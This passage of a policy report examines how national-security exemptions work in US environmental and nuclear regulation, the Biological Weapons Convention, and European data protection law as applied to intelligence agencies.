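| Commercial sterilisation, mainly of medical equipment | 40 | Nearly half |
| Processing of taconite, a low-grade iron ore | All | Whole industry |
| Copper smelting | 1 | One of two working smelters |
| Coke ovens, which make fuel for blast furnaces | All | Whole industry |

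The case for the exemptions is that the country needs reliable electricity, steel and sterile medical equipment, and that plants that cannot meet a new limit might close. The proclamations asserted, in nearly identical words, that the necessary technology did not exist in a commercially viable form.

That assertion is hard to reconcile with the public record. The NRDC lawyer reports that some coal plants and sterilisers received exemptions even though their own emissions data showed they could already comply. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke ovens would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges", but six weeks later Trump determined that the technology they needed was unavailable. Some of the suspended requirements, such as regular checks for leaks, hardly depend on new technology.

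The exemption relieved these plants of duties, but none of them moved, changed its products or joined a defence programme. NRDC says the duties suspended for the sterilisers included continuous emissions monitoring and quarterly reports. Suspending these also removed some of the data needed to measure the exemption's effects, which is a form of shielding.

Without the exemptions, the plants that already complied would have continued as before, and most of the others would have had to install controls or ask the EPA for more time. According to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, the EPA had estimated that its chemical rule would cut toxic emissions by more than 6,200 tons and lower cancer risk near the plants by 96%. The exemptions threaten only part of that benefit, because they cover a minority of the plants and delay the rule for two years. NRDC also blames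 them for a rise in coal pollution in 2025, which is doubtful because the new coal limits were not due to take effect until July 2027. The EPA was already reconsidering several of the rules and might have weakened them anyway, but only after a public process that the proclamations avoided.

NRDC and its partners have brought five lawsuits. The U.S. government (2026) argued in a May brief that the Clean Air Act's review procedures bar such suits and that a court may not order relief against the president. The coal case, which twelve groups filed in June 2025, was still open in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. If the government's argument succeeds, nobody outside the White House will be able to enforce the statute's two-part test.

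### Reactors without a civilian licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States, but the Energy Department has long written its own safety rules for its weapons plants and research reactors. In May 2025 Trump ordered the department to open its authorisation process to private developers and set a goal of at least three new test reactors reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. A reactor reaches criticality when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, which must happen before it can generate power.

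The department chose ten companies for the programme that August. They had to use their own money and sites but did not need an NRC licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). Utility Dive reports that the programme also promised a fast track to a later NRC licence, so a company could build its prototype outside the civilian system and then return to it to sell the design.

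Four companies met the deadline. Antares Nuclear's reactor reached criticality at Idaho National Laboratory in June 2026. Valar Atomics followed the same month in Utah, on a site that the Department of Energy says was empty nine months earlier. The department's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* reports that Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics came next, and that Oklo was the fifth to reach criticality, with a reactor on private land.

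The department also changed its safety rules while these companies were designing their reactors. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reports that the department revised the rules without public notice and released them only after NPR revealed the changes. The new versions dropped hundreds of pages of security requirements and loosened protections for groundwater. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longtime critic of the industry, worried about the combination of new rules and tight deadlines.

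Developers argue that the NRC's process suits finished power stations better than experiments. TechSpot quotes Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, as saying that "the NRC is not built for R&D" and that researchers "have to turn reactors on" to learn how they behave. The reactors are also small, which limits the worst accident they could cause, and the Energy Department has decades of experience with test reactors. NRC staff still took part in the reviews of the Antares and Aalo designs, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Aalo and Antares progress on Reactor Pilot Program*.

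This is the clearest displacement of the three cases, although it involved a change of legal route and not necessarily of location. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application to build its Aurora power plant because the application lacked safety information. The American Nuclear Society's *The deadline arrives* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Energy Department approved the preliminary safety analysis for an Aurora plant under construction at Idaho National Laboratory. Oklo may have submitted a better analysis the second time, so the approval does not prove that the department's standards are lower. But Oklo did take a commercial design to a different authority after the civilian regulator had turned it down.

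Some commercial work is also relabelled as testing. The programme is for test reactors, but Taylor said after Valar's success that its reactor "was built to make power". In any young industry it is hard to distinguish an experiment from a first commercial product, and here that distinction determines who checks the design.

Some of this work would have happened under the NRC. The American Nuclear Society's *Launching into tomorrow* notes that Kairos Power is building demonstration reactors outside the Energy Department's programme. Kairos received an NRC construction permit in 2023, about two years after applying. Other companies would probably have started later, and a few might never have raised the money. The programme therefore seems to have added some reactors and moved others out of NRC licensing. Five small reactors with at most about half a year of operation provide far too little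 evidence to show whether they are more dangerous than they would have been under an NRC licence.

Companies do not need a military customer to join the pilot programme, but some of these companies also hope to supply the armed forces. The Pentagon wants small reactors for its bases under a separate programme, Janus. A military transport plane flew Valar's prototype to Utah.

### Oil and gas in the Gulf

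The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife experts before they carry out or permit projects that could harm a protected species. A committee of senior officials can exempt a project, normally after an application, a hearing and a finding that no reasonable alternative exists. Under a separate clause, the committee must approve any exemption that the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for "reasons of national security". The Act does not define that phrase or specify what the Secretary's finding must contain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

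Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a finding in March 2026 for all oil and gas work under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf. The committee approved the exemption unanimously on 31 March. Most of its members said they had no discretion to refuse. The exemption was the first on security grounds and covers all current leases, and new ones issued through 2029, for as long as the work on them lasts.

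Hegseth was mainly concerned about lawsuits. Environmental groups were suing over the government's 2025 assessment of how drilling affects wildlife, and he argued that a court could halt production, disrupt military operations and help Iran and Russia. The concern had some basis, since a Maryland judge had struck down the previous assessment in 2024. Industry groups warned then that a gap before the next one could stop or seriously slow all operations in the Gulf.

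But the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) reports that the judge delayed the ruling's effect and the new assessment arrived in time, so no gap occurred. Oil companies had been following the wildlife rules while they drilled, and NRDC says production was at a record high. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump officials exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* reports that the administration approved a $5 billion BP drilling project in the Gulf in the same month as Hegseth's finding. Without the exemption, drilling would most likely have continued under the existing rules, though a court might have interrupted it.

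The rigs stayed where they were and the companies kept selling oil to the same customers, but their work now legally counted as a national security need. This is close to relabelling, except that the government applied the label, and the label is partly accurate because certain military bases get their fuel directly from Gulf refineries.

Despite the exemption, the Endangered Species Committee (2026) ordered agencies to continue the "avoidance or minimization measures" in the existing wildlife assessments. The Congressional Research Service took this to mean measures the agencies had adopted before consulting the wildlife experts. If so, the order may not preserve a plan the experts added to stop ships from striking Rice's whales. Only about 51 of these whales remain, and the 2025 assessment concluded that drilling was likely to jeopardise the species without such a plan.

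The exemption also weakened outside challenges, much as the fighter training waiver did the following month. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit over the 2025 assessment because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). In November district judges dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself. In the last ruling, the judge held that the case belonged in the appeals courts and did not decide whether the exemption was lawful (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*). Challenges continue in one of those courts, the Fifth Circuit.

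### Data centres on military and Energy Department land

AI companies have also gained access to defence land. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Defense Department to lease suitable land on military bases to data centre developers, and the Energy and Interior departments to offer their own sites. The Energy Department selected four, including Oak Ridge, home of the Y-12 weapons plant. The order also asked agencies to identify types of data centre work that could skip detailed environmental assessment.

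A project can qualify for this lighter review if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or if it protects national security. It does not have to use government land, so a large data centre on private land could also qualify. Developers who choose a base may therefore be more interested in space and power than in avoiding environmental rules.

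In one of his May 2025 nuclear orders, however, Trump told the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities, where appropriate. Neither the lease nor the designation makes a company's AI model a defence project, and the same data centre could train models for civilian customers. The lighter review applies to the building's construction and does not change any safety duty that covers the models inside.

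### What made the exemptions attractive

Convenience probably explains much of the demand for the air exemptions. A company could apply by email and did not have to change how it operated, while a reactor developer had to finance a project and satisfy the Energy Department's reviewers. The United States also has many more chemical plants than reactor start-ups, which partly explains the difference in numbers.

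The companies in all three cases could also keep their commercial business. Polluters and oil producers kept selling to their usual customers, and reactor developers gained a quicker way to test designs they hoped to sell to civilian buyers. Moving into a secret weapons programme would have been far less appealing, because secrecy restricts what a company can sell and whom it can hire.

Legal certainty was another attraction, especially in the Gulf. Oil companies were already following the wildlife rules, so they probably valued relief from those rules less than protection from a court order that could stop their work. The air exemptions last two years at a time, so they offer less certainty than an exemption that can last as long as an oil lease.

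The wording of an exemption matters less if no official is willing to grant the exemption. Every earlier president had left section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act unused, and hundreds of companies applied only after the EPA advertised the exemption and set up an inbox for requests. A long record of disuse is therefore weak evidence that an exemption will stay unused under a government that wants to grant it.

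## Did the biological weapons ban leave room for dangerous research in the name of defence?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does not exempt armed forces. Its members, which numbered 186 at the end of 2024 (State Department, 2025), promise "never in any circumstances" to make or keep biological weapons. The treaty still leaves defence laboratories a good deal of room, because the ban depends on what the work is for, and they don't have to apply for a waiver.

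### How Article I works

The first part of Article I bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The second part covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" to use them in war or for any other hostile end.

A flat ban on dangerous germs would have stopped hospitals from studying disease and companies from making vaccines, so the drafters made legality depend on purpose. Quantity can help show purpose, since a few grams may be enough to test a vaccine but no medical use would explain a stockpile of several tonnes. Between those amounts, the same stock can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

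The hard case is threat assessment, which means studying how an enemy might attack so that a defence can be prepared. A government might hear, for example, that a rival has a germ that the national vaccine may not stop. Its scientists need a sample to test the vaccine. If they cannot obtain one, they may decide to make it, and they would then have both the germ and the skill to make it again. Their purpose may be entirely protective, but it is set out in plans and instructions that outsiders cannot read and that a later government could change.

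Article I also does not mention research. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* traces how American officials filled that gap. In 1969 a memorandum from Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, allowed research into offensive aspects of germs if it was necessary to work out defences. A second memorandum, in 1975, allowed "vulnerability studies", but neither expressly authorised anyone to create new germs. In 1989 the commander of the Army's main biodefence laboratory told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make germs more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By the mid-2000s the government had changed its reading of the treaty, though the wording was the same, and several American agencies were doing or planning research of that kind.

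In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk pointed out that offensive and defensive research differed only in intent, which made abuse both more likely and harder to detect. A Defense Department official replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult to write.

The convention has no inspectors to check the intent behind a state's research, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors can enter military sites. Since 1987 members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories and defence programmes, but the commitment is not legally binding and many states ignore it. Just over 110 sent a declaration in 2024. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

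### Three secret American projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three classified American projects that tested the limits of Article I. Almost everything the public knows about them comes from the three journalists who broke the story, as Enemark warns, and from the official responses collected in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001).

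In Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet-designed bomb for spreading bacteria. The agency feared the bomb was for sale and had tried and failed to buy one. The testers used harmless substitutes for the germs, and officials said the model had no fuse. In Bacchus, in 1999 and 2000, the Defense Department assembled a small production plant in Nevada from parts anyone could buy. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and whether such a plant could be detected. The plant also made only harmless substitutes.

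Jefferson concerned a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal and that appeared to defeat Russia's vaccine. The United States had asked Moscow for a sample but did not receive one, so the Defense Department planned to make the strain itself and test the American vaccine against it. Later accounts, including Enemark's, describe this work as completed by early 2001. But on the day of the disclosure, the department's spokesperson, Victoria Clarke, said it had not yet made the strain and would not start until lawyers had finished their reviews and Congress had been briefed.

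The government said all three projects had a protective purpose and had passed legal review. Its lawyers had disagreed about Clear Vision. Some argued the tests were lawful if nobody intended to use the device in an attack, while other officials held that a bomb is made to do harm whatever its owner intends. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty.

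The critics have the stronger argument about Clear Vision because Article I's exception for protective purposes covers germs but not weapons. For weapons, the only test is what an object was "designed" to do. James Leonard, who led the American delegation when the treaty was negotiated, said the drafters intended this difference. Otherwise any country could have built every component of a weapon and called it defence. The officials' best reply is that a model without a fuse or live germs is not a weapon, though the treaty also bans "equipment" and "means of delivery".

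The other two projects, Bacchus and Jefferson, are easier to defend. The Bacchus plant was built from ordinary commercial parts, and it is hard to say that these were designed for hostile use. Enemark nonetheless calls the project's legality "at best questionable", on the view that the plant itself was equipment for a hostile purpose. Jefferson responded to a known threat, planned to make only a small quantity and had a vaccine to test, which is close to what the protective exception was written for.

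American criminal law is more permissive than the treaty. A 1990 statute punishes anyone who makes or keeps a biological weapon, but its definition leaves out a "delivery system" held for protective or other peaceful purposes. Congress gave officials an exception that the treaty's drafters had withheld, and it is the closest thing to a true exemption in this history. It may explain why some officials thought Clear Vision was legitimate.

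The United States did not include any of the three projects in its yearly declarations to other members. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to object if another country had done such work, and that other governments could now more easily pass off their own programmes as defensive. Leonard doubted that the disclosures would matter much, since marginal violations rarely become big issues unless some country has another reason to raise them.

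Later events strengthened the European complaint about double standards. In 2004 an official of a new US federal biodefence centre said its tasks ranged from acquiring and modifying germs to packaging and dispersing them. Enemark observes that an offensive programme would involve the same tasks. The following year the State Department cited published Chinese studies of how germs behave in the air as possible signs of an offensive programme.

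Enemark also doubts that creating entirely new germs helps much with defence. Planners who imagine what an enemy might build tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do, and the number of possible threats is too large to prepare for one at a time. Each new germ could also leak or be stolen. Enemark prefers medicines that work against many diseases and better systems for spotting outbreaks, though these would not address the case of a government that has good intelligence about one particular weapon.

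Some countries ran their defence research more openly. In 2007 Germany's military medical programme did no classified research, and civilian authorities inspected it regularly. A committee of outside experts audited Canada's programme every year. Both programmes were far smaller than the American one, and Germany's had fewer than a hundred staff, so they gave up less by being open.

### The inspection system that failed in 2001

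Less than six weeks before the disclosures, the United States had ended the one serious attempt to give the convention an enforcement system. Since 1995, negotiators had been working on a protocol, an additional treaty that would require member states to declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and submit to investigations of suspected violations. By July 2001 they had a compromise text of 218 pages. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, then announced that his government could not support it, even with changes (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). According to the Arms Control Association, he also declined to endorse further negotiations.

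Mahley's main argument was that inspectors would look in the wrong places. Chemical weapons require ingredients that relatively few plants can make, and those plants have recognisable features. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites. States would therefore declare a nearly random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating. The US government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

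He also argued that the protocol would put legitimate work at risk. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most secrets to lose. Declarations detailed enough to cover all biodefence work would expose its weak points, while less detailed ones would let a country that was cheating hide its work at sites it did not have to declare. Companies feared that an inspector could infer trade secrets from the size and layout of a factory. Delegations also disagreed over trade, as some wanted the protocol to end the separate export controls that the United States and its allies maintained.

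Other governments protested. New Zealand's disarmament minister called the decision "a serious setback", according to Scoop's *US biological weapons stand a serious setback* (2001). Leonard had told a congressional committee two weeks earlier that the text was imperfect but that completing it would make the United States safer, according to the government transcript, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a response to the American withdrawal, urged the negotiators to keep working under the mandate that members had given them in 1994, which had no time limit.

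Mahley was probably right that routine visits would have caught few weapons programmes, but his case was weaker on the other measures. If states must declare their biodefence sites, an undeclared site is suspicious as soon as anyone finds it, even if no visitor ever uncovers a weapon. Investigators of an unusual outbreak do not need to choose the right laboratory in advance, because they can trace it from the victims.

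The timing raised the question of whether Washington had rejected the protocol to protect its secret projects. Clarke answered "Absolutely not" and said the text's biggest flaw was that it would make biodefence very hard. Clarke's two statements are compatible only if the three projects played no special part in the decision, and outsiders can't establish that. The talks could have failed even without American opposition, because the delegations were far apart on export controls.

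### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The largest known violation of the convention, the Soviet biological weapons programme, did not rely on the exception for defence. The Soviet Union was already expanding the programme when it became a member in 1975. Part of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that passed for a state pharmaceutical company making vaccines. The armed forces funded Biopreparat, and by most accounts it grew to employ tens of thousands of people. The Soviet government presented military work as civilian, the reverse of the relabelling in the Gulf of Mexico cases.

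In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, the city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The security police confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists kept notes and tissue samples. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible.

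One of those scientists was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, Meselson took a team to the city to interview the victims' families and work out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow band that ran south from the laboratory, the way the wind had blown that day, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The accident could easily have been worse if the wind had blown north, towards the city centre.

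The investigation succeeded even though it came thirteen years late and lacked most of the medical records. A similar team in the spring of 1979 would have had far more evidence, which is a strong argument for the outbreak investigations in the protocol that Mahley rejected. It is a weaker argument for routine visits, because Biopreparat's buildings were meant to resemble vaccine factories and might have misled inspectors.

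A narrower exception for defence would have made no difference in Sverdlovsk. Nobody could justify filling weapons with anthrax as protective work, and the Soviet government denied that the weapons existed instead of trying to. It could use its right to make vaccines to disguise the programme but not to excuse it legally, so the failure was one of detection. The Soviet case is therefore poor evidence of the effect of exemptions, even though it involved more people, more germs and more deaths than anything in the American record.

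Secrecy made the accident more dangerous. Doctors who believe they are treating food poisoning will look for bad meat, and people downwind will not know they have been exposed. This is the same kind of harm as shielding, but it resulted from a state's decision to break a treaty, whereas the harm at Y-12 and the other American weapons plants resulted from a gap in the law.

### What Moscow believed about American biodefence

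American defence research seems to have helped sustain the Soviet biological weapons programme. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stockpile and turned the remaining work into a largely unclassified medical programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later defected, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues did not believe this: "we thought the Americans were only wrapping a thicker cloak around their activities" (quoted in Enemark).

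Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had an offensive programme, and Article I gave them no way to check. They could see that American military scientists were still handling anthrax and other possible weapons, which the treaty allowed, and they knew how well they were hiding their own programme behind similar work. Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites in December 1991. By his account, the tour convinced him that no offensive programme existed, but his superiors still wanted a report saying that one did.

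Visits changed the mind of Alibek, a well-informed sceptic, contrary to Mahley's view that even very intrusive ones would reveal little. But they did not persuade officials whose careers depended on the threat. Generals and leading scientists had built large institutes around the weapons, and some of them obstructed both Gorbachev and Yeltsin when they tried to close the programme. Alibek also had reasons to portray his former colleagues as misled and not merely ambitious. Mistaken fear of the Americans was probably only one of several things that sustained the programme, which might have survived without it.

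Lawful defensive work in one country can increase dangerous work in another, because a rival may see a vaccine for soldiers as preparation for a first strike. This effect matters more than exactly how much it contributed in the Soviet case. Enemark reports that before the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders grew more worried about an Iraqi anthrax attack after tests on captured Iraqi soldiers suggested they were protected against the disease. The model of volume and hazard in this report's opening leaves out this effect because it counts only one country's activity.

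### Accidents and attacks from permitted work

The American cases after 2001 are better evidence about the treaty's exception, because nearly all the work was lawful. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. After an investigation of more than eight years, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court heard the evidence.

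The FBI relied partly on a genetic match between the spores in the letters and those in a flask Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, reviewed that work. It agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly and that the results were consistent with the flask as a source. But it found the link weaker than the investigators had suggested, and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that its case rested on all the evidence, including Ivins's behaviour and his late nights in the laboratory.

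If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack in modern American history came from inside the country's own biodefence programme. The institute needed anthrax to test vaccines, and Article I allowed it to keep some. The risk lay in giving people access to it, and no military exemption created that risk. Before the attacks, federal law required university and Army laboratories alike to register if they shipped the most dangerous germs, but not if they only held them.

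Congress closed the gap in 2002. Laboratories that hold listed germs, including military ones, must now register, submit to inspections and have their staff vetted. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian federal public health agency, used this power to order the military institute at Fort Detrick to stop its work with these germs for months, mainly because it lacked a reliable way to decontaminate waste water.

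Outside regulation did not stop Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, from supplying laboratories with live anthrax that was supposed to be dead. A private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in one of Dugway's samples in May 2015, and the Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had been making the same mistake for more than ten years. By July the department had traced live samples to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and the count rose to nearly 200 as it followed material that recipients had passed on. About half of the supposedly dead batches still in Dugway's stock contained live spores. Nobody fell ill, though some workers took antibiotics as a precaution. Army investigators criticised a complacent culture and recommended action against 12 people.

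The CDC, a civilian agency, had made a similar mistake in 2014, when it exposed dozens of its own staff in Atlanta to possibly live anthrax that scientists there wrongly assumed they had killed. Congress's auditors later counted at least 21 similar failures with dangerous germs across American laboratories between 2003 and 2015. Dugway stands out for how many shipments it sent and how long the error lasted, and an outsider discovered it. These facts suggest poor checking, but they do not show that Dugway's military status was the cause, because it was a major supplier and had more opportunities to repeat the error.

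The larger change after 2001 was the growth in biodefence work. Enemark reports that federal spending on it rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. Most of this paid for harmless things such as detectors, training and disease surveillance. But Congress's auditors found that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment also rose, from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. Some of the early increase may reflect existing laboratories complying late with the new registration rule. The auditors also found that no federal agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories the country had in total, or how many it needed.

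Very little of this growth seems to have come from work moving into defence programmes. Biodefence had been almost entirely military, but after 2001 much of the new money went through civilian health agencies to universities and research institutes. The work spread from a few Army sites to hundreds of civilian ones. Adding laboratories raises the total risk even if each is as safe as before, and each new one trains more people to handle dangerous germs. The added work may have reduced other risks, for instance by producing vaccines, but a count of laboratories can't measure that.

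### Accusations and negotiations in 2026

Governments still accuse each other of hiding weapons behind defence. The table gives the State Department's findings of April 2025.

| Country | American finding | Main grounds given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | Absorbed the Soviet programme; has never declared its military sites; is renovating a Soviet-era military institute |
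| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | Able to produce agents for military use; no declaration since 1990 |
| Iran | Raises concerns; has not given up the intention to do offensive research | Dual-use research at military-linked universities; few and incomplete declarations |
| China | Raises concerns | Military research on toxins; no evidence that it dismantled an earlier programme |

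The findings on Iran and China are about purpose, and they show how little Article I settles. The State Department admits that it has difficulty telling some permitted Iranian health and biodefence work from prohibited work. Its charge against Russia is firmer and dates back to at least 2005, when it accused Moscow of running an offensive programme and implied that Russia might be abusing its right to a defensive one (Arms Control Today, 2005). The published grounds are thin for so serious a charge, since a state might also renovate a laboratory and keep it secret for defensive reasons. The department presumably has classified evidence, but that does not help other members of the convention judge for themselves.

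In 2022 Russia became the first state to use the convention's complaint procedure, alleging that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia in the Security Council. Feshchuk reports in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии* that in June 2026 a Russian general, Alexei Rtishchev, claimed that documents released by the American director of national intelligence proved that Ukraine had broken the convention. No international body has upheld the charge.

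A worker from a plague research centre died in Siberia in 2026, and Russia released few details. In October the United States warned Moscow that its silence was contrary to its international health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reports that Washington formally asked for more information. The death is not evidence of a weapons programme, because plague occurs naturally in parts of Russia and public health laboratories study it. But other governments had to ask Moscow for the facts, as they had after the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak.

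Members of the convention have returned to verification in a working group that has been meeting since 2023. Progress has been slow because decisions require consensus. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The working group's August 2026 session made some progress on a body to review scientific developments, but members remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. Only five days of negotiation then remained, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Those days are 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 is due to consider the result. In a message to the group, UN Secretary-General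 António Guterres listed the lack of any way to verify compliance among the convention's main weaknesses, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The United States now says it wants verification too. President Trump called for stronger enforcement in a speech to the United Nations in September 2025. In March 2026 his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told the Senate that officials were trying to make an AI verification system for the treaty a reality "in the very near term", but he did not explain how the system would work (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026).

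Such a system might answer part of Mahley's objection. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images from tens of thousands of sites, far more than inspectors could visit, and pick out the few that deserve a closer look. It could not examine the inside of a closed military laboratory unless the government that owns the laboratory handed over records or let someone in. Even with full access, there would still be the question of whether a device built to understand an attack is a weapon, which divided American lawyers over Clear Vision.

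## How far does data protection law reach intelligence agencies?

Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about people. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, European data protection law, as the courts now read it, depends more on who handles the data than on the purpose of the work. Intelligence agencies get much of their information from telephone and internet companies, so a rule that binds those companies can limit even an exempt agency.

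### The layers of European law

The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which ranks above the GDPR, reserves national security to the member states and does not mention data.

Article 2(2) of the GDPR excludes all processing of personal data "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law", and a recital gives national security as an example. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. The same article also excludes member states' work under the common foreign and security policy, and criminal investigations by the police, which a separate directive covers.

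Article 23 applies only where the GDPR applies. It lets a state pass a law restricting particular rights and duties, such as a person's right to see their own file, for reasons that include national security and defence. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law must specify details such as the categories of data and the safeguards against abuse. A government that relies on Article 23 must justify each restriction, and a judge can review the justification, whereas a government that relies on Article 2(2) does not have to justify itself under the GDPR.

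The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has a similar structure. Article 1(3) excludes state activities concerning security and defence, while Article 15(1) lets states restrict confidentiality on security grounds if the restriction is proportionate. For years, governments and privacy groups disagreed about which provision applied to government orders to telecom companies.

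### What the Court of Justice decided in 2020

Two sets of cases settled most of that dispute. *When is mass surveillance justified?* (Woods, 2020) traces the British set to a complaint that the campaign group Privacy International brought in 2015 before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against the country's intelligence agencies. A 1984 statute let ministers direct telecom operators to give the agencies bulk records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. In the other set, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and several allies challenged French and Belgian laws that required companies to keep such records on all their customers.

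The governments argued that EU law did not apply to these measures because they protected national security, which was each state's own responsibility. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this in October 2020. It reasoned that Article 15(1) sets conditions for national security measures and would lose "any practical effect" if all such measures fell outside the directive. The court therefore read the exclusion in Article 1(3) as covering only what the state does itself.

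The judges then reasoned that when a law makes a telecom company keep records or hand them over, the company is the one processing the data, so the directive applies. Article 4(2) of the treaty did not change this conclusion. A state may decide what its security requires, but it must still follow EU law when it pursues that security through a regulated company.

In a 2006 ruling that supported the governments' position, the same court had held that airlines' transfers of passenger data to American authorities fell outside the data protection directive then in force, because the transfers served public security. The judges replied that the old directive had excluded security processing regardless of who carried it out, whereas the GDPR's exclusion for crime and public security covers only processing by public authorities.

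According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law forbids states from making companies retain or transmit everyone's traffic and location data indiscriminately, even to safeguard national security. An exception for retention allows a state to order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time, subject to independent review, if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.

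Because of that exception, the court had to define national security for the whole Union. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) reports that the court defined it as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. Serious crime and general tension belong to public security, a lower category. The two categories overlap in practice, and the article questions whether anyone can say when a foreseeable threat has become a general one.

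National courts soon applied the exception differently. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat justified general data retention, and in the same week Belgium's constitutional court struck down the Belgian retention law. The French government has since ordered retention one year at a time, which suggests that a temporary exception can last as long as a government is willing to renew it.

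### The same data, obtained in two ways

An intelligence agency that wants a record of every call on a national mobile network could break into the network's equipment and copy the records without the company's knowledge. Because no company would have to do anything, neither the GDPR nor the ePrivacy Directive would apply. The agency would still have to obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court.

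Now suppose the agency orders the company to send it the same records every night. The purpose and the data are unchanged, but the company has to extract and transmit the records, which brings the order under EU law. Under the Privacy International ruling, such a blanket order is unlawful. The agency could instead limit its order to identified suspects. Alternatively, during a serious threat, the government could require the company to store the records and let the agency request particular ones with independent approval.

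The more covert method thus faces fewer European rules. In practice, surveillance often combines the two methods. Sweden's signals intelligence agency taps the cables that carry traffic across the border, but Swedish law requires the cable operators to route that traffic to handover points. The rules that apply once an agency has the data are also disputed. Verfassungsblog interprets the case law as covering an agency's own use of data that companies first collected, but the 2020 judgments are clear only about the companies' part.

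Direct interception still has legal limits. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but found Sweden's safeguards inadequate, partly because people had no effective way to have the interception reviewed afterwards.

### Britain's certificates

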